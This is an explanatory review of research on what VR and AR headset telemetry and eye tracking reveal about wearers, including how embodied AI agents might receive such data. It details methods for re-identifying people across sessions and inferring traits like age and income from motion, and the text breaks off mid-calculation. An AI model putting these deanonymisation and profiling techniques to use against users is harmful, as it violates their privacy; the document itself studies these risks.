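# What embodied AI agents can infer about people from motion and gaze data

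## What a headset records and who receives it

A virtual reality (VR) headset covers the wearer's eyes with a display that shows a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality devices, including some smart glasses, add pictures or sound to the wearer's real surroundings. Engineers often group both under the name extended reality (XR). A headset must keep measuring how the wearer turns, leans and reaches so that it can redraw the scene correctly many times a second. Researchers have used those measurements to recognise people and to guess their age, state of health and habits. Companies now also put conversational AI systems into headsets and glasses, where these systems could receive the same measurements.

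### Motion, eyes, fingers and face

The sensors' basic output is headset telemetry, the stream of positions and rotations of the wearer's head and hands. As Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, a consumer system usually tracks the headset and two hand-held controllers. It records three numbers for each object's position (left or right, up or down, forward or back) and three for its rotation, 60 to 144 times a second. Each reading therefore contains 18 numbers, and ten minutes of play at the lowest rate produces about 650,000.

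Some of this data is close to a body measurement. The headset's height when the wearer stands upright depends on their stature, and how far the controllers reach depends on arm length. The rest reflects habit and physiology, such as how fast the wearer swings a hand or how long they take to start moving after something appears.

Some headsets also record where the eyes point and how they move. These gaze data include fixations (pauses on one spot), saccades (the quick jumps between pauses), blinks and pupil size. Apple Vision Pro tracks each eye with infrared cameras and lights that project invisible patterns onto it, according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025). Headsets include eye tracking partly to support foveated rendering, which saves processing power by drawing fine detail only where the wearer is looking. The game No Man's Sky adopted the technique for PC headsets in September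 2026, and Johnson (2026), in *No Man's Sky Adds PC VR Eye-Tracked Foveated Rendering*, linked this to the coming launch of Valve's Steam Frame, a headset with eye tracking. Valve released the Steam Frame that same month (Johnson, 2026, *New VR Games & Releases October 2026*).

Finger tracking produces far more values than controller tracking does. In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) recorded body motion, gaze, finger joints and facial expressions with a Meta Quest Pro headset and condensed each second into summary statistics. Each second produced 165 values for body motion and 1,820 for hand joints. Tracking of bare hands may become more common, since Heaney (2026) reported in *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* that Meta's next device, due in spring 2027, has eye tracking and comes without controllers by default.

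### From the sensors to other people

In a program that several people use together, the data pass through four stages.

1. **The device.** The headset's own software handles the raw sensor output, camera images included. Under Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the Quest Pro converts images of the eyes into an estimate of gaze direction and then deletes the images, though a crash report may carry recent gaze estimates to Meta's servers.
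2. **The application.** A game or meeting program receives positions, rotations and, on some platforms, gaze directions as numbers, which Meta calls "abstracted" data. On the Quest Pro an app gets gaze estimates in real time once the wearer agrees, and Meta states that it does not control what an outside developer then does with them. Apple does not pass gaze to apps at all and requires them to ask for hand data. For Android XR, Google's system for headsets and glasses, Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR* lists eye, face and hand tracking among the data that an app must request. The position of the head does not appear on that list.
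3. **The server.** The application forwards the telemetry to an external computer that connects the participants.
4. **Other users.** The server passes the stream on so that each participant's device can draw everyone else's avatar, the figure that represents a person in the virtual space. On VRChat, a social VR platform, avatars could already show gaze and eyelid movement, and a test version added built-in support for full facial expressions in October 2026, as Luna (2026), in *VRChat Gets Native Face Tracking Support In Open Beta*, reported.

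Nair and colleagues point out that the data can lose detail at each stage, because programs compress and filter them, while observation becomes easier to do and harder to notice. The server, the application and the device maker can usually infer whatever a fellow player can, and often more precisely.

Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") and found that outsiders get motion data through ordinary use, without having to break into anything. Device makers get the best data, but they are identifiable companies that risk lawsuits and lost reputation if they misuse it. Developers and fellow users watch sessions live. A fellow user can even film an avatar on the screen and use software to recover the positions of its joints, though the footage may be short or partly blocked. Other observers work later from stored recordings.

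Stored recordings are plentiful because of games such as Beat Saber, in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music with a virtual sabre in each hand. Players who want a place on the public leaderboards must upload a recording of their movements so that the site can check the score for cheating. Hundreds of thousands of people have recordings on public VR leaderboards, according to *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026). Much of the research relies on these files because anyone can download them without access to the player's headset or network.

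Nair and colleagues illustrate the risk with a public figure who uses VR for work under a corporate account, plays games in the evening under another name, and visits adult services under a third. An observer who sees all three accounts could connect them from the person's movements. Using a different avatar for each account may not prevent this, because physique and muscle memory are hard to change.

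### The wearer and the bystander

Headsets and glasses also carry outward-facing cameras, which record other people and their surroundings. Telemetry and gaze data describe the wearer, but this footage raises a separate privacy problem because bystanders have not chosen to wear a device. Google's rules for Android XR treat the two kinds of data differently, according to a statement published by Skarredghost (2025). An app needs camera permission to see the outside world. If it asks for the "selfie" camera instead, it receives a video of the wearer's avatar, which software generates from head, hand, eye and face tracking. The app can thus receive the wearer's movements as video without seeing their face. Video from the outward-facing cameras also contains information about the wearer's head movements, because the cameras move with the head.

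### Where an AI agent sits

*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, 2025) defines embodied AI agents as AI systems with a visual, virtual or physical form that lets them interact with a user and with their surroundings, which includes robots. For headset data, it is enough to consider AI systems that appear as a character in a headset or speak through glasses, and that receive sensor data about the person they talk with. Examples are a computer-controlled guide or companion in Horizon Worlds, Meta's social VR platform, and Meta AI in glasses, which answers the wearer's spoken questions using the glasses' camera and microphone.

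An agent can operate at any stage of the data flow. A character that a developer builds into a game can use whatever data the game receives, including gaze data if the wearer has allowed it. A bot that joins a social platform as an ordinary user receives what other users receive. A headset maker's assistant is closest to the sensors. But an agent may not be given all the data available at its stage. A large language model (LLM), a conversational AI model trained on text, gets no information from movement if its developer gives it only a transcript of the wearer's speech.

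Glasses currently provide less of this data than headsets do. The first Android XR glasses from Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, on sale from 10 December 2026, have cameras and speakers (Hayden, 2026, *Android XR Glasses from Warby Parker & Gentle Monster Coming Dec. 10th*). Findings about controllers and eye trackers apply to glasses only to the extent that the glasses have comparable sensors.

### Recognising a person and guessing a trait

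Studies of these data have two different goals. Re-identification means recognising that a new recording belongs to a person already on record, even under a different name or avatar, for example by linking a gaming account to a work account. Attribute inference, which many papers call profiling, means predicting a personal characteristic that is not recorded in the data, such as the age of an unknown player.

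The same motion data and learning method can be used both to re-identify people and to infer their attributes. Ibragimov and colleagues observe that a researcher can often turn a recognition model into a gender model just by replacing the names in the training data with gender labels. Re-identification requires an earlier recording of the target, but attribute inference requires only earlier recordings of other people whose traits the model's builder knows, so it can work on someone on their first day in a headset.

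This difference determines how to design a fair test. A re-identification test needs separate recordings of the same people in the training and test data, while an attribute test needs people who are absent from the training data. If a researcher running an attribute test cuts each participant's session into one-second pieces and splits them at random between training and testing, the model can learn to recognise participant 7 and repeat the label "woman" from training. It would then score well on the test but fail on people it had not seen.

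For each trait in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) compared two groups and held back 20 people from each for testing. Jarin and colleagues divided their 20 participants into five groups and always tested the model on a group it had not trained on.

### Reading an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure is meaningful only when compared with chance, the accuracy that guessing would reach. On a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, chance is 50%. With unequal numbers, always giving the more common answer does better. More than 80% of the players whom Nair and colleagues surveyed for their attribute study were male, so a program that always output "male" would have been right over 80% of the time. The researchers therefore balanced the two groups for every trait, which makes 50% the baseline throughout. Results from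 small test groups also need caution, because guessing could easily produce 55 correct answers about 100 people.

The chance level for re-identification depends on the size of the candidate pool, the set of people from whom the system must pick the right one. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of a system that is right half the time. With two candidates it does no better than a coin toss, but with 55,000, where a random guess succeeds about 0.0018% of the time, it is extremely powerful. Among their 134 works, they found only one that explicitly measured how its accuracy changed with pool size, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

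Per-recording accuracy is the share of single recordings that a model classifies correctly. Per-user accuracy is the share of people it classifies correctly after combining each person's recordings. Per-user accuracy is usually higher because errors partly cancel out. In the version of the attribute study that tested 50 traits, Nair and colleagues sorted players into two groups by country with 60.3% accuracy per recording. When they averaged the results of 100 recordings per person, accuracy rose to 81.7%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote over 100 recordings would have been right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that a model that misclassifies one of a person's recordings tends to misclassify that person's other recordings too.

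The higher figure also depends on the observer having a lot of data. The model used the first 1,024 readings of each recording, or 7 to 17 seconds, so 100 recordings gave it 12 to 28 minutes of movement. In the re-identification study by Nair and colleagues, the median of the 55,541 leaderboard players had uploaded 14 recordings.

Many papers report an F1 score instead of accuracy. Imagine that 20 people out of 100 have a certain condition, and a model flags 25 people, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

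F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The model is right about 85 of the 100 people. A model that flagged nobody would still be right about 80, but its F1 score would be zero, which is why researchers like the measure for rare traits. For common traits, a model can get a high F1 score without telling people apart. If 80 of the 100 people had the condition, flagging everyone would give a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 89%. Jarin and colleagues report F1 scores of up to about 90%, calculated per one-second block of data. Judging such a score requires knowing how common the trait was among the participants and whether the researchers averaged the score over both answers.

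### What researchers have studied

The September 2026 review by Ibragimov and colleagues shows that the field is young and its coverage uneven. Of the 134 papers reviewed, 100 appeared after August 2022. Sixty-two propose or test attacks, meaning methods for inferring something from motion or gaze, and another 50 deal with defences. Among the attack papers, 49 study recognition of individuals, 8 study demographic traits such as age or gender, 8 health and bodily signals, 7 mental states such as stress or attention, and 3 intentions or preferences. These counts total more than 62 because seven papers cover more than one kind of inference.

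Head movement appears in 40 of the attack papers, hand and eye movement in 28 each, full-body movement in 3 and facial movement in 1. Ibragimov and colleagues say the counts differ mainly because head and hand tracking have been standard on consumer headsets for much longer than face or body tracking.

The evidence on re-identification is therefore much broader than the evidence on any personal trait, and claims about health or mood often rest on a few small experiments. This is partly because the review excludes general sensing research with no clear connection to immersive systems, such as clinical studies of what eye movements reveal. No paper in the review tests all five kinds of inference on the same people, and none combines head, hand, eye, face and body data in a single attack.

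## Identifying people from head and hand motion

People can recognise their friends from movement alone. In a 1977 experiment that Nair and colleagues recount, Cutting and Kozlowski attached eight markers to the bodies of six people and found that friends could name the person from the moving markers 38% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. A VR headset tracks only three points, so it was unclear whether its motion data would be enough to identify someone. Before 2023, researchers had tested identification from motion in VR on groups of 16 to 511 people.

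### 511 people watching videos

In *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video*, Miller, Herrera and colleagues (2020) recorded 378 visitors to a technology museum and 133 people on a university campus. Each participant watched five 20-second panoramic videos in a headset and answered questions about each one in VR. The researchers had collected the data to study emotional reactions to video, so they had not chosen a task that would make people easy to tell apart.

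Researchers cut head and hand telemetry from 511 people into one-second pieces and summarised each of the 18 tracked numbers by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of spread), which gives 90 values per second. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on an answer, to match each piece to a person, using less than five minutes of data per person. They then tested it on a video and a questionnaire held back for each participant, taking its most common prediction across all the seconds as its answer. It identified the right person 95.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

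The headset's height above the floor was the most useful value for identifying people. Scrambling it cut accuracy by about ten percentage points, far more than scrambling any other value. The angle of the controllers at rest also helped, since some participants let their arms hang and others crossed them. With only the headset's three rotation angles, which is all that some simpler headsets measure, accuracy fell to 19.5%.

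The experiment's weakness is that each person's data came from one sitting, often about ten minutes long and never more than 30, during which nobody took the headset off. The system could therefore have recognised how the headset sat on someone's head that day, or where they stood. Miller and colleagues checked for the effect of standing position by deleting all horizontal coordinates, and accuracy was still 92.5%, but this check does not rule out headset fit or that day's posture. *Truth in Motion* (2023), by members of the team that later studied Beat Saber, argued that the experiment did not necessarily prove that an observer could link one session to the next. *Personal Identifiability and Obfuscation of User Tracking Data From VR Training Sessions* (2021) had already tested the idea on a VR training application and found that accuracy dropped notably between sessions.

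### 55,541 Beat Saber players

Nair and colleagues tested identification across sessions with 2,669,886 recordings by 55,541 players from BeatLeader, a leaderboard site for the VR game Beat Saber. The players lived in more than 40 countries and used more than 20 types of headset in their own rooms. A typical recording lasted about three minutes. Each file held the player's telemetry, the position and timing of every block in the game, and details such as the headset model and the player's settings. The identification system did not use the headset model or settings.

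Recordings less than ten minutes apart counted as one session, which gave an average of 13 sessions per player. Training used 70% of the sessions, and the rest were split equally between finding players the system tended to confuse, tuning, and the final test. The training and test data almost always came from different days. The system also could not recognise players by their favourite songs, because the leaderboard keeps at most one recording of each player on each "map", a song with its own pattern of blocks.

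#### The 232 features

The researchers analysed the moments when players cut a block, since all players then respond to a similar event. Each sample covers the second before the cut and the second after it. For each second, the researchers computed the same five statistics as Miller and colleagues, but wrote rotation as four numbers (a quaternion) instead of three angles. Three position values and four rotation values, times five statistics, times three tracked objects, make 105 features per second. Another 22 features describe the cut itself, including the block's colour and position, the sabre's speed and angle, and how far the cut missed the block's centre. Each sample therefore has 232 features.

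The researchers compared several feature sets on 500 randomly chosen players. Each sample in the table is data from around one cut, and the last column gives the result after combining 15 samples per player.

| Features | Number | Correct per sample | Correct per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and hand statistics, rotation as three angles | 90 | 69.3% | 93.4% |
| Head and hand statistics, rotation as four numbers | 105 | 80.1% | 96.6% |
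| Description of the cut only | 22 | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| One second of motion around the cut, plus its description | 127 | 83.8% | 98.2% |
| One second before, one second after, plus the description | 232 | 93.2% | 100% |

The top row uses the method from the 511-person museum experiment. It reached 93.4% on a pool of nearly the same size, this time with training and testing data from separate sessions. The museum result therefore holds across sessions, at least in a game where everyone repeats the same kind of movement.

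#### Three layers of classifiers

To identify people from the features, the researchers used LightGBM, a gradient boosting program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. LightGBM identified 93.2% of single samples in the 500-player trial, compared with 84% for the best neural network and 32% for a random forest. But its training time and memory use grow with the square of the number of people. Training one classifier for all the players would have taken more than seven days and nearly four terabytes of memory, so the researchers divided the work among 25 smaller ones.

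1. The first layer has ten classifiers, each trained on about 5,550 players. Every sample goes to all ten. A classifier always names somebody, even if the right player is not in its group, but it is usually most confident when the right player is there.
2. The second layer has ten more classifiers, trained on the same players shuffled into new groups. A player now competes with different rivals, so the two layers tend to agree on the right name and disagree on wrong ones. The system adds the logarithms of the probabilities from both layers and picks the player with the highest total.
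3. The third layer deals with lookalikes. Using the sessions set aside for this purpose, the researchers linked each player whom the system got wrong to as many as five players who resembled them. Players joined by such links formed a group, and five more classifiers each learned to separate the members of one group. If the first two layers name someone in such a group, its classifier makes the final choice.

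One layer alone identified 90.2% of the players, two layers 91.0% and all three 94.3%.

#### How much data an observer needs

After training on five minutes of data per player, the system picked the right person out of 55,541 in 48.45% of cases from a single two-second sample. Accuracy rose to 73.20% with ten seconds of test data, 92.78% with a minute and 94.33% with 100 seconds. At 100 seconds, the system still misidentified about 3,150 players, though the right player was among its top three candidates 97.25% of the time.

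Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for the roughly 5,000 players who had uploaded at least 100 recordings, but players with five or fewer were significantly harder to identify. Nair and colleagues doubt that the amount of data explains this, because a single five-minute session is enough to produce all the training samples. They think practice makes people's movements more consistent. BeatLeader users tend to be practiced players, since they had modified their game to compete, so a system might do worse on casual players or people trying VR for the first time.

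#### People who are not on file

The main test assumes that everyone the system meets is already in its training data. To relax this assumption, Nair and colleagues took 5,554 players from the training pool and 5,554 newcomers. The system's first two layers tend to match a newcomer to two different people, with low confidence. The researchers trained an additional model to detect these signs using 90% of the players, then tested it on the remaining 1,110. It correctly classified 92.6% of them as known or new, including 93.3% of the known players and 91.9% of the newcomers.

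That test had equal numbers of people on file and strangers, which will rarely be true in real settings. Suppose an observer with the same error rates watches 1,000 people, of whom 50 are on file. The system would flag about 47 of the 50, but also about 77 of the 950 strangers. Most of the people it flagged would be strangers, and it would assign each of them someone else's identity. The observer could require more confidence before accepting a match, but would then miss more of the people on file.

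### How many bits a body gives away

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. Ten such answers can single out one person among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The number of bits needed for a pool of N people is the base-2 logarithm of N:

log₂(55,541) ≈ 15.8 bits

For the 511 people in the museum experiment it is 9.0 bits, and for everyone on Earth about 33.

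The two most useful features in the LightGBM model were the headset's highest positions before and after the cut, which depend on the player's height and posture. The next six appeared to measure how far the player's arms reach. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features provide about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people (2¹² = 4,096).

This explains why such a simple method worked so well in 2020. Height, arm length and resting posture can be enough to tell 511 people apart, even if no one moves in a distinctive way. Nair and colleagues later applied their own techniques to the same data and raised accuracy from 95.0% to 99.8%. Both results rely on data from a single sitting, so the improvement doesn't show that people can be identified across sessions.

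The 12 bits from height and arm reach are about 3.8 too few to identify one player among 55,541. If these measurements divided the players evenly into 4,096 types, each type would contain about 14 people. Real bodies are not spread evenly, so an unusually tall player would stand out, while one of average height would share a type with many more than 13 others. The system has to separate players of the same type by the way they move.

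The researchers measured each feature's contribution by information gain, the total reduction in the model's error from using that feature. Movement features supplied 73.9% of the gain, body measurements 22.9% and descriptions of the cuts 3.2%. These percentages do not translate directly into bits. The eight body-size features account for 10.2% of the gain and about 12 bits. At that rate, all 232 features would supply well over 100 bits, far more than is needed to pick out one player in 55,541, so the features must overlap heavily. For instance, headset height is nearly the same before and after a cut.

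The same overlap makes it hard to predict how accuracy would change in a larger pool. *Truth in Motion* suggested that bigger datasets might show identification among 100,000 people or more, which would take 16.6 bits of information. Ibragimov and colleagues note that datasets now exist with recordings from as many as 105,000 people. They recommend that researchers report accuracy for several pool sizes instead of just one.

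### Days, weeks and months later

Recognising someone a month later requires motion features that stay stable over time. In *Exploring the Stability of Behavioral Biometrics in Virtual Reality*, Liebers, Burschik and colleagues (2023) asked participants to play the same Beat Saber song at home three times a day, on at least two days a week, for eight weeks. Fifteen people completed their recordings. The researchers removed the players' height by expressing each hand's position relative to the head, then trained a random forest on statistics from each song.

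A model trained on songs from players' first day identified them in other songs from that day with an F1 score of 86%. The score fell to 71% on the second day and 48% by the fourth. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the decline as a fall from 86% to 71% over time, which covers only the first two days. For the eight participants who played on at least eight separate days, the score fell from 83% on the first day to 27% on the eighth, when guessing would give about 12.5%.

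Retraining recovered much of the lost performance. A model trained on the first seven days scored 71% on the eighth. These numbers are rough because there were so few participants, and one of them caused a visible bump in the curve. Players' movements did change, though, and one player moved their head less and less over the weeks. Liebers and colleagues found no relation between how much participants' game scores improved and how much harder they became to recognise.

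Differences between the two studies could explain why one system lost track of eight people while another could pick out one person among 55,541 in the same game. Liebers and colleagues trained on one day of play, while Nair and colleagues used 70% of each player's sessions. Liebers and colleagues' 15 participants mostly had little VR experience, and experienced players are easier to recognise. Their study also excluded height, which is the strongest single feature and one of the most stable. Nair and colleagues recognised players across days, but they do not report how accuracy changed with the time between training and testing, so it is unclear how long recognition lasts.

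Research in social VR also suggests that the number of recorded sessions matters. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) recorded 232 people in eight weekly sessions of about half an hour, 764 hours in total. People became much easier to identify with more recorded sessions. Longer sessions helped less, and a longer delay between training and testing made identification harder. *Kinetic Signatures* tested 24 people doing VR sports and exercises and recognised up to 90.91% of them after one week, using both body-size and movement features. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024) reported that people remained identifiable even when the signal was degraded.

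A single old recording therefore seems to lose much of its value for identification within weeks, while a file that keeps growing loses far less. A company whose application someone uses every week gets such a file without special effort. The evidence for longer gaps is thin. Liebers and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of medium-term change in full-body VR movement, which merged datasets spanning 7 to 18 months and found differences in how consistently people moved.

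### From one game to another

Nair and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show tracking across applications, because all their data came from one game. This is the most important limit for their example of the public figure with three accounts. Larger datasets have not solved this. The largest public collection covers about 100,000 people and two applications, Beat Saber and the painting program Tilt Brush, but each person appears in only one of them.

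Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, recorded 49 people who each used five applications for 10 to 15 minutes. The applications were two rhythm games (Beat Saber and Synth Riders), two shooters (Superhot VR and Half-Life: Alyx), and a virtual room for free conversation with an experimenter.

Their main model used similarity learning, which converts each stretch of movement into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart. To recognise someone, the system finds the stored embedding nearest to the new one. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which has one output for every person in its training data, it can therefore recognise people it wasn't trained on, as long as it has a reference recording of them. The researchers trained the model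 on 23 people, tuned it on 9 and tested it on the remaining 17.

The paper's best-known figure, 78.5%, is the accuracy when the stored references came from all five applications, including the one in which the system was trying to recognise the person. Frizzo and colleagues incorrectly cite it as accuracy across applications. The researchers also tested references from one application against new data from another, which is the comparison needed to answer the privacy question.

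| Reference and new data | One 15-second stretch | Ten minutes | Right person in top three, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Different applications | 18.0% | 30.8% | 56.0% |
| Guessing among 17 people | 5.9% | 5.9% | 17.6% |

Identification across applications is about three times better than guessing with a short stretch of motion and five times better after ten minutes. Accuracy after ten minutes ranged from 9.0% to 57.7%, depending on the pair of applications. It was above 50% when the researchers matched the two shooters, which allow similar free movement, against each other. Over one-minute intervals, the left controller travelled about 42 metres on average in Beat Saber and 7 in the conversation. A person's movements in two different games can differ more than the movements of two people in the same game.

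An ordinary classifier, trained on part of every person's data from every application, identified only 43.2% of samples from the 49 people. It identified 68.7% in Beat Saber, but 27.8% in Half-Life: Alyx and 28.4% in the conversation. Beat Saber may be unusually favourable for studying identification because it makes everyone repeat similar movements.

Schach and colleagues report that Baldoni and colleagues (2025) got a similar result. Baldoni's team recorded two groups of 30 people, with each group using two applications. Models trained on one application recognised about 30% of people in the other, compared with about 3% by guessing. Models tested on the same application they had trained on sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy.

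The Schach experiment made identification easier by having each participant use all the applications in one visit, so the system didn't have to handle changes over days or weeks. The figures for the same application also compare parts of a single short recording. But the researchers made identification harder by discarding the headset's position, and with it the player's height, to stop the model from relying on where people stood. An observer who wanted to link accounts would have no reason to discard height, since it stays the same when people change games. In the 511-person experiment, which did use height, a system trained on the videos and tested on the questionnaires, or the reverse, was still right 89% to 91% of the time. Both tasks involved standing nearly still, in one sitting, which made identification easier. Still, the 18% figure probably understates what an observer could do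 with the full data.

Schach and colleagues called the threat "moderate at best" in 2025. The journal version (Schach, Rack and colleagues, 2026) described current risks as limited but likely to grow rapidly as models generalise better. An AI character in a single application could probably recognise a regular visitor who comes back under a new name, if it receives telemetry. Linking that visitor to an account in a different kind of application would be much less reliable, though a shortlist of three that contains the right person more than half the time could help someone who also has other clues.

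### Other devices and newer models

Changing headsets seems to interfere with identification less than changing games does, though the evidence comes from small groups. R. Miller, N. K. Banerjee and S. Banerjee (2021) recorded 41 people throwing a virtual ball with three headsets (Oculus Quest, HTC Vive and Vive Cosmos). Frizzo and colleagues report that the study's system had an equal error rate of 1.38% to 7.78% across devices. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly rejects the right person as often as it wrongly accepts someone else. It applies to checking one person against one record, which is much easier than searching many records. If an observer compared a recording with 55,541 stored ones and wrongly accepted 1.38% of them, the search would produce about 770 false matches.

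In the Beat Saber study, players with a Valve Index, which tracks movement very precisely, were easier to identify than average, and those with Windows Mixed Reality headsets were harder. Most players presumably used the same headset in training and testing, so some of the accuracy may come from quirks of the equipment, such as tracking errors or the player's floor height setting. Nair and colleagues did not test how well the system identified players after they switched headsets.

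An identification model can sometimes work on new people and new equipment without retraining. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) trained a similarity model on people playing Half-Life: Alyx, then applied it to a separate dataset with different people, different tasks and three types of device, where it also worked well. This makes identification easier, since an observer can reuse one model and needs only a short reference recording of each new person. The result does not show that the model can match someone's recording in one game to their recording in another, a task on which Schach and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply.

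In an April 2026 benchmark, Frizzo and colleagues compared eight neural network designs on the Half-Life: Alyx dataset. The dataset covers 71 people who each played for about 45 minutes on two different days, in different chapters of the game. The researchers trained the models on data from the first day and tested whether they could recognise the players on the second. They again removed the player's height and compared three versions of the movement data: positions, velocities and accelerations.

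The best designs were a convolutional network (which scans the signal for short patterns), a temporal convolutional network (which does so over longer spans) and S4D, a newer kind of model called a state space model. The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, did worst, probably because the dataset was small and there was no large body of movement data to train it on first. Accelerations were the best input and positions clearly the worst. Accuracy rose with more test data, and after about ten minutes velocities worked as well as accelerations. Except for two of the weaker designs, the networks that worked on the movement signal itself beat a simpler network that received only summary statistics. Nair and colleagues had found the opposite, with LightGBM on summary statistics beating neural networks, but they had 500 people in that trial and gave every model a description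 of the block that the player was cutting.

The benchmark shows that identification can work across two days in a game with varied, unscripted movement. But its pool is almost 800 times smaller than the Beat Saber pool, and both sessions come from the same game. Frizzo and colleagues leave transfer between applications to future work. The main limit that Nair and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 therefore remains. Researchers have identified people in other games and on other devices, but only in pools of dozens to a few hundred. They have not shown that they can pick someone out of thousands after that person moves from one application to another.

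Nair and colleagues speculated that software for extracting 3D movement from ordinary video might one day be used to match a person's VR recordings to surveillance footage. The results of identifying people across two games suggest this would be hard, because the match would have to work despite the change from gaming to walking down a street and from precise sensors to a camera.

### Motion as a login

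The motion features that threaten anonymity could also replace a password. Checking whether a person is who they claim to be is called verification. It compares the person's motion only with the record of the person they claim to be, so it avoids the problem of picking one person out of a huge pool. Wrongly rejecting the account's owner is annoying, but accepting an impostor is worse because it lets a stranger into the account.

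Some systems verify the user's identity in the background. Jeon, Lim and Kim (2025) trained a small classifier for each user on 221 features from the headset and controllers, recorded as people grabbed objects, pointed and typed. The training data came from the legitimate user and a few other people who stood in for attackers. The researchers tested the system with 24 participants. Other systems ask for a deliberate gesture. Rack, Schach and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Passwords*, had users write a password in the air with a controller, so that an impostor would need both the word and the owner's way of writing it. Their dataset contains 80 writing sequences from each of 48 people. Frizzo and colleagues suggest motion checks for surgical training platforms and for access to dangerous machinery.

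Because people's movements change over time, a login system trained only on the first day would lock out more and more of its rightful users, so it has to keep updating each person's record. Someone who briefly got in could then train the system to recognize their own movements, unless updates required a second check.

Another difficulty with motion login is that leaderboards and other users already have people's motion data. Nair and colleagues compare motion login today to unlocking an account with a fingerprint when pictures of that fingerprint are already online. People also can't change their height or habits the way they can change a leaked password.

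Recognizing people from their motion can make a password leak worse. Ibragimov and colleagues describe an attacker who obtains the password to one XR account and uses the movements linked to it to find the owner's other accounts. If the owner reused the password, the attacker can get into those too. The attacker does not need to be sure of each match, because they can check it by trying the password. Even the weak matching between applications that Schach and colleagues measured could therefore help an attacker who has only a short list of accounts to search.

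## Guessing age, income and other traits from Beat Saber recordings

An observer with no earlier recording of a player can still try to guess their age, health or income from how they move. Cutting and Kozlowski, who showed in 1977 that people can recognise friends from moving markers, also asked viewers to judge sex from such markers, and the viewers were right up to 63% of the time. According to Nair and colleagues, later laboratory studies reached 79% and 83% for sex, and another distinguished children from adults 66% of the time. In their own study, Nair and colleagues tested whether as much can be inferred from a game that tracks only the head and two hands, and they covered many traits besides age and sex.

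### The players and their answers

The researchers worked with BeatLeader's administrators to survey the site's users between 15 April and 1 May 2023, and received 1,006 responses. About 50 questions covered demographics, health, body measurements, experience with sport and music, computer equipment, and the clothes and shoes people wore while playing. Participants gave links to their leaderboard profiles, and the researchers took up to 100 recent recordings from each. Participants received no payment but could add a badge to their profiles.

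The sample does not resemble the general population. A large majority of respondents were men, many were students (54% of those who answered), and few had ever married (7%). They were also keen players. The results cover 830 people with 100 recordings each, which suggests that the researchers left out anyone who had uploaded fewer. The median player in the study of 55,541 people had uploaded only 14.

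All the answers are self-reported, and some are hard to give accurately, such as one's average reaction time in milliseconds. The health questions were broad. One asked whether the person had ever been diagnosed with a physical disability or any other physical health condition, which could cover asthma as well as a missing limb. 156 people said yes. Every question was optional, but the researchers recorded a yes or no to this one for all 1,006 people, so they probably counted a blank as "no".

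The researchers then turned each trait into a question with two possible answers, for example "never married" against everything else. Informal conversations with privacy experts guided the choice of traits, according to *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data* (Nair, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study. Some traits seemed obviously inferable (height), some likely (age) and some merely possible (footwear).

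For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle. Of the 834 people who gave their weight, only 98 were in the weight test. The height test included 191 players, which is the number expected if the researchers compared people shorter than 1.70 metres with people of at least 1.90 metres. An accuracy of 87% on height therefore means that the model could usually tell short people from very tall ones. That is a modest result, given that the headset records its height above the floor, but some players may have set their floor level wrongly.

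### The model

The researchers trained a separate small Transformer for each trait, using the first 1,024 frames (readings) of a recording as input. Each frame contains 21 numbers, because rotation again takes four numbers instead of three.

The network converts each frame into a list of 24 numbers and adds information about the frame's position in the sequence. Two attention layers then compare every frame with every other frame and give more weight to those that help with the answer. A final step reduces the result to a single number that indicates one of two answers. Computation grows with the square of the number of frames, so the researchers stopped at 1,024 frames. To classify a person, they combined the outputs for all of that person's recordings.

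Training and testing took an average of 37 minutes per trait on one gaming computer, so a curious developer or fellow player could afford to do the same.

### The claim that 37 of 45 traits were predictable

Nair and colleagues posted the study on 30 May 2023 and replaced it with a substantially revised version on 10 June. In the May version, they tested 45 traits and reported that at least 37 were predictable "with high statistical significance", meaning that guessing would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. The test set for each trait included only 20 people.

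Scored per person, the model was right for 17 of 20 people (85%) on both age and income, which the researchers split at $100,000 a year. It was right for 13 (65%) on sex and 12 (60%) on physical disability, and did no better than chance on political orientation and mental disability. Scored per recording, its accuracy was 71% for age, 61% for income, 59% for sex and 57% for physical disability.

To judge these numbers, imagine someone who tosses a coin for each of the 20 people. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 right, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has all 20:

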